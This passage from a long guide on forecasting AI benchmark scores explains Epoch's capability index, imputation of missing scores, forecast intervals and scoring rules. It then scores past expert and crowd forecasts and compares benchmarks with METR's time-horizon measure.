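If the test produced 20 independent errors, each RMSE would be uncertain by about 16%, or 1.5 points for an RMSE of 9.5. The real uncertainty is larger because the same few models set records on several benchmarks, so the errors aren't independent. The difference between 9.5 and 8.2 could easily be chance. Both methods' advantage over extrapolating directly from dates is more believable, but still far from certain.

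At least one score appears to be wrong. The leaderboard lists Qwen2.5-72B at 1% on the hardest MATH problems and its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, at 38%. This looks like a failure to read the newer model's answers. The error wouldn't lower the frontier, but it would distort PC-1 and any curve fitted to all models.

Pimpale and colleagues also warn that some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead. The models were also all open, and nearly all came from before developers began training models to reason at length.

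### An index fitted to incomplete scores

Principal component analysis needs a table with few gaps, and frontier developers change the benchmarks they report every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes an index that tolerates gaps. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Taking logits of both sides gives

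logit(score) = α(C − D)

so each extra unit of capability adds α to the logit. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a high α, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of capability. One that mixes easy and hard questions has a low α. Psychologists use a similar formula, called item response theory, to score people on exams, but they apply it to single questions, and the index uses a model's score on the whole benchmark.

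Suppose model A has been run only on an old benchmark with α = 3 and D = 1.5, and scored 82%. The logit of that score is 1.5, so the model's capability is 1.5 + 1.5/3, or 2.0. On a newer benchmark with α = 4 and D = 2.5, model A should score σ(4 × (2.0 − 2.5)), or 12%. This calculation works only if the two benchmarks are on the same scale, which is established using other models that have been run on both.

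The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They fitted all the values of C, D and α together by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

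The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 1 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 values to estimate, with about five scores for each.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula contains no dates, but the frontier has risen roughly linearly since 2023, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

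The fit has a mean squared error of 0.0098, so it typically misses a single score by about 10 percentage points. A version with straight lines that stop at 0% and 100% fitted about equally well, so the data don't establish the exact shape of the curve. The original version assumed that every benchmark runs from 0% to 100%, but Epoch now adjusts scores for guessing and faulty questions before fitting.

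### A forecast for a new benchmark

Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 4. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should have a logit of 4 × (2.65 − 3.0) = −1.4, which is a score of 20%. If frontier capability grows by 0.55 per year, after one year it is 3.20, the logit is 0.8 and the score is 69%. The one-year forecast is 60% at the low end of the growth interval, 0.45, and 78% at the high end, 0.67. The central forecast reaches 90% after about 1.6 years.

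These figures assume that the forecaster knows D and α. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. If the forecaster already knows the current frontier score, D isn't needed, because the forecast becomes

future logit = current logit + α × growth in capability

The slope is then the main problem. If the best model scores 20% today and capability grows by 0.55, the forecast for next year varies enormously with α:

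| Slope α | Gain in logits | Score in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 43% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 87% |

A forecaster can estimate α by running older models on the new benchmark. In the example, o1 should score about 5%. If the benchmark has 100 questions, comparing o1 with GPT-5 gives an estimate of α with a standard error of about 1.4, so all three slopes in the table would be plausible. Running more models makes the estimate more precise, as long as some of them score well above zero.

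A borrowed slope can make a forecast badly wrong. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in nine months. A slope of 4 and growth of 0.69 units a year, the faster rate that the researchers found for recent models, would have given a forecast of 20%. A correct forecast would have required a slope of about 10.

### Changes in the trend

An index provides a longer series than any single benchmark, so it should make changes in the pace of progress easier to see. The researchers fitted a line to frontier capabilities up to September 2024 and compared it with the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because it fell just before developers changed their training methods. Every record-setting model after that date was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The line was slightly too low, which is fairly encouraging for such a hard case.

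They also built a detector for accelerations. It fits two connected straight lines to the frontier, estimates the date where they meet, and raises an alarm if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. On the real data, it put the break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold for an alarm.

A forecaster who accepts this break would use the later slope. In the worked example, that slope, 0.689, gives a score of 80% in a year, while the earlier slope gives 50%. The gap between these forecasts is wider than the 95% interval around the average slope, which runs from 60% to 78% and is valid only if a single line describes the whole period.

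The researchers tested the detector's reliability on artificial data. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

With so many false alarms, an alarm should change a forecaster's mind only a little. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, and that the detector would notice 90% of real accelerations. The probability after an alarm is

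(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 37%

The researchers themselves recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a scale with larger numbers. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, 167. According to Epoch, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to 1 September 2026.

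GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 23 points, and 14 points a year is about 0.61 units a year. This rate is between the original estimate for the whole period and the estimate for the period after the break. The conversion is approximate because the two versions use different sets of scores.

The same conversion allows a rough check on the original trends. GPT-6 Astra came out almost 13 months after GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5's 150 points, growth of 0.55 units a year gives about 164 for September 2026, and 0.689 gives 167. The faster slope was almost exactly right, although one model is weak evidence for a trend. The index shows no sign of another acceleration as large as the one in 2024.

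As with the Artificial Analysis index, a forecast of the index itself needs to specify the edition, because each new score or benchmark slightly changes the whole fit, including the values for old models.

### Filling in the missing scores of an existing model

The common factor is more useful when the model already exists and somebody has published a few of its scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in the table had a score. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the others. It converts percentages to logits, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and estimates

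value = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction from two factors

The offsets play much the same role as C and D in Epoch's index. The correction accounts for models being better at some kinds of task than others, which a single number can't represent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors and predicted hidden scores best with two. One tracks general ability. The other separates coding and long-document tasks from web search and competition mathematics, and doesn't rank models by strength.

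When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. They then looked for small sets of benchmarks that predict the rest:

| Known scores | Median error |
|---|---|
| half of the model's published scores, chosen at random | 4.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 | 3.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (cheaper to run) | 4.55 points |
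| five scores of a newly released model | 4.8 points |

The last row is the fairest test because, for each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only data from before its release, plus five of its own scores. In their examples, the error falls sharply as the first few scores are added.

Half of the predictions were off by more than the median error of 4.8 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a few misses were very large. But the published scores vary with luck and the harness, so no method could get the error close to zero with these data. BenchPress predicts what a company or leaderboard would probably publish, which may differ from the result of a careful independent run.

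BenchPress starts with five scores that already show how capable the new model is, and estimates how that capability is spread across benchmarks. Forecasting a year ahead, for a model that nobody has built, also requires predicting the capability itself. In the worked example, uncertainty about growth alone moves the forecast by about nine points either way, even with the slope known exactly.

BenchPress can still help with such a forecast by filling gaps in the frontier series when a developer stops reporting a benchmark, though the forecaster should give an estimated score a wider margin of error than a measured one. It can also help identify suspicious results. If a model scores 20 points above the prediction on one public benchmark, leaked questions or a new speciality could explain the difference.

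### Errors that averaging removes and errors it keeps

Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect of errors that affect only one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 4, and leaked questions add 0.8 logits to a model's result on one. The model's estimated capability rises by 0.8/4/10, or 0.02 units, which is about two weeks of progress at 0.55 units a year. Lucky runs, odd harness settings and faulty questions average out in the same way.

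If a developer trains for all ten tests and gains 0.8 logits on each, the estimate rises by 0.2 units, or more than four months of progress. Adding benchmarks doesn't help, because the average of equally inflated scores is just as inflated. The inflation doesn't show up in the fit either, because a model with an extra 0.8 logits on every test produces exactly the same scores as a more capable model without them. If the gain from such training grows by 0.4 logits a year on every benchmark, it adds 0.1 units a year to the trend, almost a fifth of the measured growth.

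*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests part of this problem by comparing benchmarks that frontier developers report with benchmarks they don't. Using only benchmarks from 2024 or later, the researchers estimated every model's capability separately from nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported set, or about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. With an average p-value of 0.22, the result is compatible with no difference, but also with a true difference of 0.3 units, or more than six months of progress. The test compares levels, so it doesn't show whether exposure is growing, and it would miss any training that raised scores on both sets.

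Specialisation causes a different error. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The top score on each benchmark tends to come from a model that is unusually good at it, so a forecast of the frontier score has to allow for specialisation. Suppose five leading models have the same general capability, and their results on one benchmark vary around the index's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The best of the five will on average be 0.58 logits above the prediction. If the index predicts 50%, the expected frontier score is 64%. For this reason, any curve fitted to all models, including the conversion from rating to score in Pimpale and colleagues' method, will tend to underestimate the frontier score.

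The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so progress in those areas counts for more than progress in areas such as writing. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimated growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This suggests that the trend doesn't depend on a few tests, but it can't show what would happen with kinds of task that the whole collection lacks.

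An accurate index doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for one benchmark. More data make the estimate of general capability more precise, but a score also depends on features of the benchmark itself, such as its slope, its faults and how hard developers train for it. The original fit typically missed each score by about 10 points, which roughly measures the effect of these features, and more data from other benchmarks won't remove that error. The index therefore helps most when a benchmark has only a few scores but resembles others in the collection. When a benchmark fits the index poorly and already has a reasonable series of its own scores, the researchers suggest that extrapolating those scores directly may work better.

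## Setting the range of a forecast and scoring it afterwards

A fitted line predicts a single score, and the forecaster still has to estimate how far off it could be. For the benchmark that rose from 20% to 45% in a year, the line predicted 73% for the following year. The uncertainty from having only 500 questions gave a 95% range of 64% to 80%. The 80% range, which should contain the outcome four times out of five, is 67% to 78%. Both ranges are too narrow because they assume that progress continues at the same pace and the test doesn't change.

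### What a fitted interval leaves out

New training methods can change the pace of progress. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, less than two months after the FrontierMath benchmark appeared, the record score rose from 2% to about 24%, an increase of 2.7 logits. A line fitted to the earlier scores would not have allowed for this. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their forecasts almost entirely to models from before the shift to reasoning models, and they warned that real progress might be faster than they forecast.

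Elicitation is a second source of error. Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for the same month, one assuming a simple harness and the other the best available, and the two were 33 points apart.

The recorded frontier also comes out too low if a developer withholds the best model's score or an evaluator publishes it after the deadline.

Maintainers may also revise the test. According to Epoch AI, a major update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, later edits changed a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks rely on live web data. A score from December 2025 therefore comes from a different test than one from December 2024.

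The ceiling can be wrong too. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% reasonable because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The best score was 40.7%. The researcher later blamed the error on giving too much weight to o3's result and relying on the difficulty levels, which were a poor guide to what models can solve. The 2026 audit suggests another reason. If faulty problems held the ceiling at about 57%, no model could have scored 75%.

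### Widening the range on the logit scale

A forecaster can give each source of error a standard deviation in logits and then combine the standard deviations. The values below are for the one-year forecast of 73%. Only the first is calculated, and the others are judgements.

| Source of error | Standard deviation in logits | Effect at a score of 73% |
|---|---|---|
| limited number of questions | 0.21 | 4 points |
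| faster or slower progress | 0.40 | 8 points |
| harness and elicitation | 0.30 | 6 points |
| revisions to the test | 0.20 | 4 points |

Past data give some support to the value for the pace of progress. On Epoch AI's original capability index, the slopes before and after the April 2024 break each differed from their average by about a third. A third of the example's yearly gain of 1.19 logits is 0.40.

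If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(0.21² + 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.58

An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the forecast. That gives 0.98 ± 0.74 on the logit scale, or 56% to 85%.

Unpublished results and a low ceiling can only lower the score, so they don't fit into this sum, but a small simulation can include them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nobody publishes the best model's score in time, which sets the frontier back by half a year, and that ceilings of 90% and 100% are equally likely.

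1. Pick a ceiling at random and start from the forecast that goes with it, a logit of 1.25 for 90% or 0.98 for 100%.
2. One time in five, subtract 0.6 logits for the missing half-year.
3. Add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.58.
4. Turn the logit into a fraction and multiply it by the ceiling.

After many repetitions, the middle 80% of the results lie between 52% and 81%, with a median of 69%. The range is now 29 points wide instead of 11, and the central forecast has fallen four points.

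The relative sizes of these errors depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. At two years, the error from the pace of progress doubles to 0.8 logits and exceeds the others. At three months, it is only 0.1, and the harness is the largest source of error. A settlement rule that fixes the harness and the test version removes most of the error in the last two rows of the table.

### Scoring a point forecast, an interval and a probability

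The simplest score for a point forecast is its absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. Percentage points are easy to read, but they treat a miss of 50% against 55% like a miss of 94% against 99%. In logits these are 0.2 and 1.8. The forecaster should choose the scale in advance, and should also compare the error with that of a simple rule such as "no change":

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the simple rule)

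A skill of 0 means that the forecast was no better than the simple rule, and 1 means that it was perfect.

For intervals, people often count how many contained the outcome. This is easy to game. A forecaster could give 0% to 100% on four questions and an absurdly narrow range on the fifth, and would still end up with the right share of hits. The interval score prevents this by charging for width:

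score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the range

Here α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allowed for, 0.2 for an 80% range, and the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better. The original and widened ranges from the example would score as follows:

| Outcome | Range of 67% to 78% | Range of 52% to 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81 | 29 |
| 75% | 11 | 29 |
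| 85% | 81 | 69 |

For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster gives a probability p. The Brier score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The log score is −ln p if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. In the example, the original range implies a 3% chance that the frontier score reaches 80%, and the simulation gives 13%.

| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Log score if yes | Log score if no |
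|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 13% | 0.76 | 0.017 | 2.0 | 0.14 |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score and log score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

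### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the largest public test of one-year benchmark forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people submitted forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In five of the questions, they predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The benchmarks included Cybench, which has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended engineering problems in machine learning. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

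| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the medians missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 40, so the skill was about 0.75. In logits, the four misses have a root mean square of 0.65, close to the 0.58 assumed in the worked example. But four errors are too few to estimate the typical error precisely. Even if they were independent, it could be anything from about 0.4 to 1.9 logits.

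The intervals look well calibrated, since on average 81% of them contained the outcome. However, the 684 valid intervals cover just five events, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome. Only about four in ten respondents gave a valid interval. The share of intervals containing the OSWorld outcome may also be out of date, because Epoch AI first recorded that outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

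AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample of experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly from everyone else's (p = 0.39).

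### Why the medians missed

The accuracy of the FrontierMath median depended heavily on when forecasters answered. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters on the leaderboard who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between them and was within a point of the outcome, but it would have missed with a different mix of early and late answers. The 24% score that prompted the higher forecasts came from OpenAI's own test, but the question was settled by Epoch AI's runs, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

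The organisers gave forecasters 35% as the Cybench record, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.1 logits from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have led to 71%, so the outdated record can explain about 9 points of the 20-point miss. Epoch AI also found from the written explanations that some forecasters judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend, and that many expected developers to hide high scores on hacking tasks to avoid scrutiny.

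People overestimated SWE-bench Verified partly because so many developers were optimising for it and scores tend to climb fast in the middle of an S-curve. They may also have started from too high a score. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because the model had five attempts at each task. The best score with a single attempt was 62%. Anyone who started from o3's figure was already 0.44 logits too high, and the median forecast's final error was 0.55 logits.

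Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit a month later found more flaws than Epoch AI had assumed, but it doesn't settle whether they held the score down.

The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is inexact because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some strong competing models. A few respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the seven tasks, apparently without checking what was possible.

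A second crowd answered the same questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. While the questions were still open, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed forecasts of 90.2% for SWE-bench Verified, 73.9% for Cybench, 72% for OSWorld and 59.8% for FrontierMath. This crowd's average error on the four was 9 points, about the same as the first crowd's 10, but it was almost exactly right on OSWorld and 19 points too high on FrontierMath. An accurate forecast on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a crowd understands that benchmark.

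### Trend forecasts for the same benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues published their trend forecasts in early 2025, soon after the survey closed. The forecasts were for January 2026, only weeks after the survey's target date, so the same outcomes can be used to score both sets of forecasts.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
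| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly closer on two benchmarks and much further off on the third. However, no RE-Bench scores with strong elicitation were public, so Pimpale and colleagues fitted the trend for that benchmark to results from METR, the research organisation that created it. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, and Pimpale and colleagues said at the time that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low.

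Three benchmarks can't show which method is better. Even if both are equally good, one will always win at least two of three comparisons when there are no ties, and one will win all three a quarter of the time by luck. The direction of the errors is more informative. Both methods forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified and too low a score on Cybench, which suggests that something about the benchmarks caused the errors, such as a low ceiling on the first or an unusually fast gain in hacking skill on the second.

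Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when frontier models would reach certain scores. They expected an RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached it by December 2025, a year ahead of the central date but within the range. A range of almost eight years is likely to contain the outcome, but the interval score would penalize its full width. Their range for a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified was much narrower, from October 2025 to September 2027.

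### Expert panels and an early contest

Forecasters in earlier contests mostly predicted scores that were too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four years. For June 2022 their central forecast was about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 57% on MMLU. The record scores were about 50% and 67.5%. The MATH forecast was off by 1.9 logits, almost twice the survey's worst error for 2025.

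The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY is a reading test with long texts. The last row concerns an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

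| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the other group's 2.3% gets 0.95, so the two groups look almost equally wrong. Their log scores are 2.5 and 3.8, so the experts' advantage looks larger under that rule.

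The forecasts of the institute's newer expert panel have also been too low. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the margin of error on its score runs from about 15% to 58%. One reader pointed out that the earlier top models had solved one problem each but together had solved three different ones, which makes the jump look less dramatic.

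The panel also predicted METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At the 80% rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

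AI Digest's enthusiasts are not necessarily better forecasters than experts, because the panels answered different questions. Some panels looked several years ahead, which gives errors about the pace of progress more time to build up. Enthusiasts can also forecast too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, answered it a week before o3 was announced. She later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

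### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The second survey from AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, covers 2026 and closed on 25 January. Its questions run until 31 December 2026, so nobody can score the answers yet. Some forecasts for the same date already look likely to be wrong.

In January, Cotra predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 points by the end of the year. The record was then 154, and she extended a trend of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, within a point of that trend. She was less successful with METR's time horizon at the 50% success rate, for which she gave a median of 24 hours and a 60% range from 15 to about 40 hours. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

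Her FrontierMath forecast shows how revising a test can determine a forecast's outcome. She calculated that 169 index points corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1 to 3, and lowered the estimate to about 80% because progress slows near saturation. Faulty problems made that score impossible on the version in use that January, but Epoch AI's corrected version in June made it possible.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold have bet on the index question from the 2026 survey. If a revision changes the index's scale, the rule in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* allows the person settling the question to adjust for the change or declare the result ambiguous. At one point traders gave a 21% chance of a final score between 165 and 170 and a 29% chance of one between 170 and 175. If the record stays at 167, that forecast will have a log score of 1.6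 (lower is better), compared with 2.1 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the market's eight bands.

### Combining a trend with judgement

A forecaster with a trend and a separate judgement can average the two in logits, giving more weight to the one with the smaller expected error:

weight on the trend = (judgement's SD)² / [(trend's SD)² + (judgement's SD)²]

Suppose the trend gives 73% with a standard deviation of the error (SD) of 0.58, while an expert forecasts 60% with an SD of 0.8. The trend gets a weight of 0.66, and the combined forecast is 69%.

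The formula assumes that errors in the trend forecast and the survey median are independent. They often aren't, because survey respondents look at the same past scores that the trend uses. On Cybench, the average of the two is 64%, still 18 points too low.

Simple trend forecasts have a good record against individual judgement. On the 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could resolve from its 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a forecast of no change or an extrapolated trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend either. Most of the questions were not about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks in 2025.

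Judgement has helped most when the forecaster knew something the fitted data left out. On RE-Bench, many people expected developers to optimise heavily for such tasks, and the survey median came much closer to the result than a trend based on weak elicitation. Judgement has done worse when people relied on how hard a test seemed, as some did on Cybench. It therefore makes sense to start from the trend, depart from it only for a specific reason, and record the size of the adjustment. Cotra's change from 85% to 80% is an example, and anyone can later check whether it helped.

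### Errors that several benchmarks share

A new training method usually raises scores on many benchmarks at once. If one arrives earlier than expected, forecasts for mathematics, coding and computer use will all be too low in the same year. Forecasters who are optimistic on one question also tend to be optimistic on others, and most answers in the 2025 survey were positively correlated.

If n errors have the same variance and every pair has the correlation r, their average is only as informative as

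n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.7. The misses of 2025 went in both directions, so the correlation was probably not extreme that year, but five outcomes are too few to estimate it.

A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% ranges would miss on four or more of five benchmarks less than 1% of the time if the errors were independent, but 20% of the time if the errors always moved together. When errors are correlated, a single year's results are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence or skill than they seem.

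To make a joint forecast, such as the chance that three benchmarks all pass 90%, a forecaster should simulate the benchmarks together. Each run draws one error for the pace of progress and applies it to every benchmark, then draws separate errors for each test's harness and revisions. Multiplying the three separate probabilities would make the estimate much too low because it leaves out the shared error.

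## Judging what a forecast score says about ability

The scoring rules for forecasts compare a prediction with a published score. A company that wants to know whether a model can take over some of its work also has to infer from the score how well the model can do the kind of task in the benchmark, and then infer from that ability how well it would perform in real work.

How much a forecast score says about ability depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the extent to which it measures what people take it to measure. A driving test in an empty car park can be fair and consistent but still have poor construct validity if examiners treat a pass as proof that someone can drive in traffic. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. SWE-bench Verified may be a good measure of how well a model fixes small, clearly described faults in Python software but a poor measure of how well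 it would do a software engineer's job.

| Inference | What can go wrong | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to ability at the tested kind of task | leaked questions, practice with the format, faulty answer keys, cheating, an unusual harness | similar results on new, private questions of the same kind in an unfamiliar format |
| From that ability to real work | missing background knowledge, vague goals, other people, costly mistakes, stricter standards | users accept the model's work, or controlled trials show that it saves them time |

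In an earlier example, a model scored 80% on a public coding benchmark but would have solved only 71% of fresh problems. If the people who maintain the software would accept half of the repairs that pass the tests, the model would produce an acceptable repair for about 36% of new faults. A forecaster who predicts a score of 90% for next year can't assume the same ratios will hold, because the next model may be trained more on the benchmark's kind of problem, or may write tidier code.

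### How METR measures a time horizon

One way to check a benchmark's construct validity is to compare it with a different measure of the same ability. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed such a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores remained unclear. Their measure, METR's time horizon, is the time skilled humans take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

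According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6, a model should complete 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks.

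The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. On tasks close to its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest, so a model doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon.

### How well benchmark scores predict it

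*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how well its capability index and single benchmarks predict the logarithm of the time horizon. The researchers fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the others, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors of a constant guess)

where the constant guess is the average of the test models. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means that the constant guess did better.

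| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 0.97 |
| capability index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond, in logits | 0.75 |
| median of 18 benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | below 0 |

FrontierMath's lead means little because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so only about four were in the test. If R² is treated as a squared correlation, four models give a 95% range from 0.20 to almost 1. The index had about 26 models, roughly twice as many as the best-covered benchmark that beat it, so about ten were in its test. Its 95% range is 0.49 to 0.96, which includes the GPQA Diamond result. The researchers excluded 20 of the 38 benchmarks from the comparison because they shared fewer than five models with METR's data.

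The negative result for SWE-bench Verified is surprising, since METR's tasks are mostly about software too, but it doesn't prove that the two measures are unrelated. Suppose four test models have horizons of 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, and a fitted line predicts four times the actual horizon for each. The line ranks the models perfectly, yet its R² on a log scale is −2.2. A small group of models that specialise in coding could shift a line in this way.

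The index can also be converted into a time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the index's original scale. GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points higher on Epoch's current scale, or about 0.74 units, so the formula gives it about 46 hours. An error of only 0.1 units would change that figure by a factor of 1.45, and the formula comes from models with much shorter horizons.

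### Why agreement between tests is weak evidence about work

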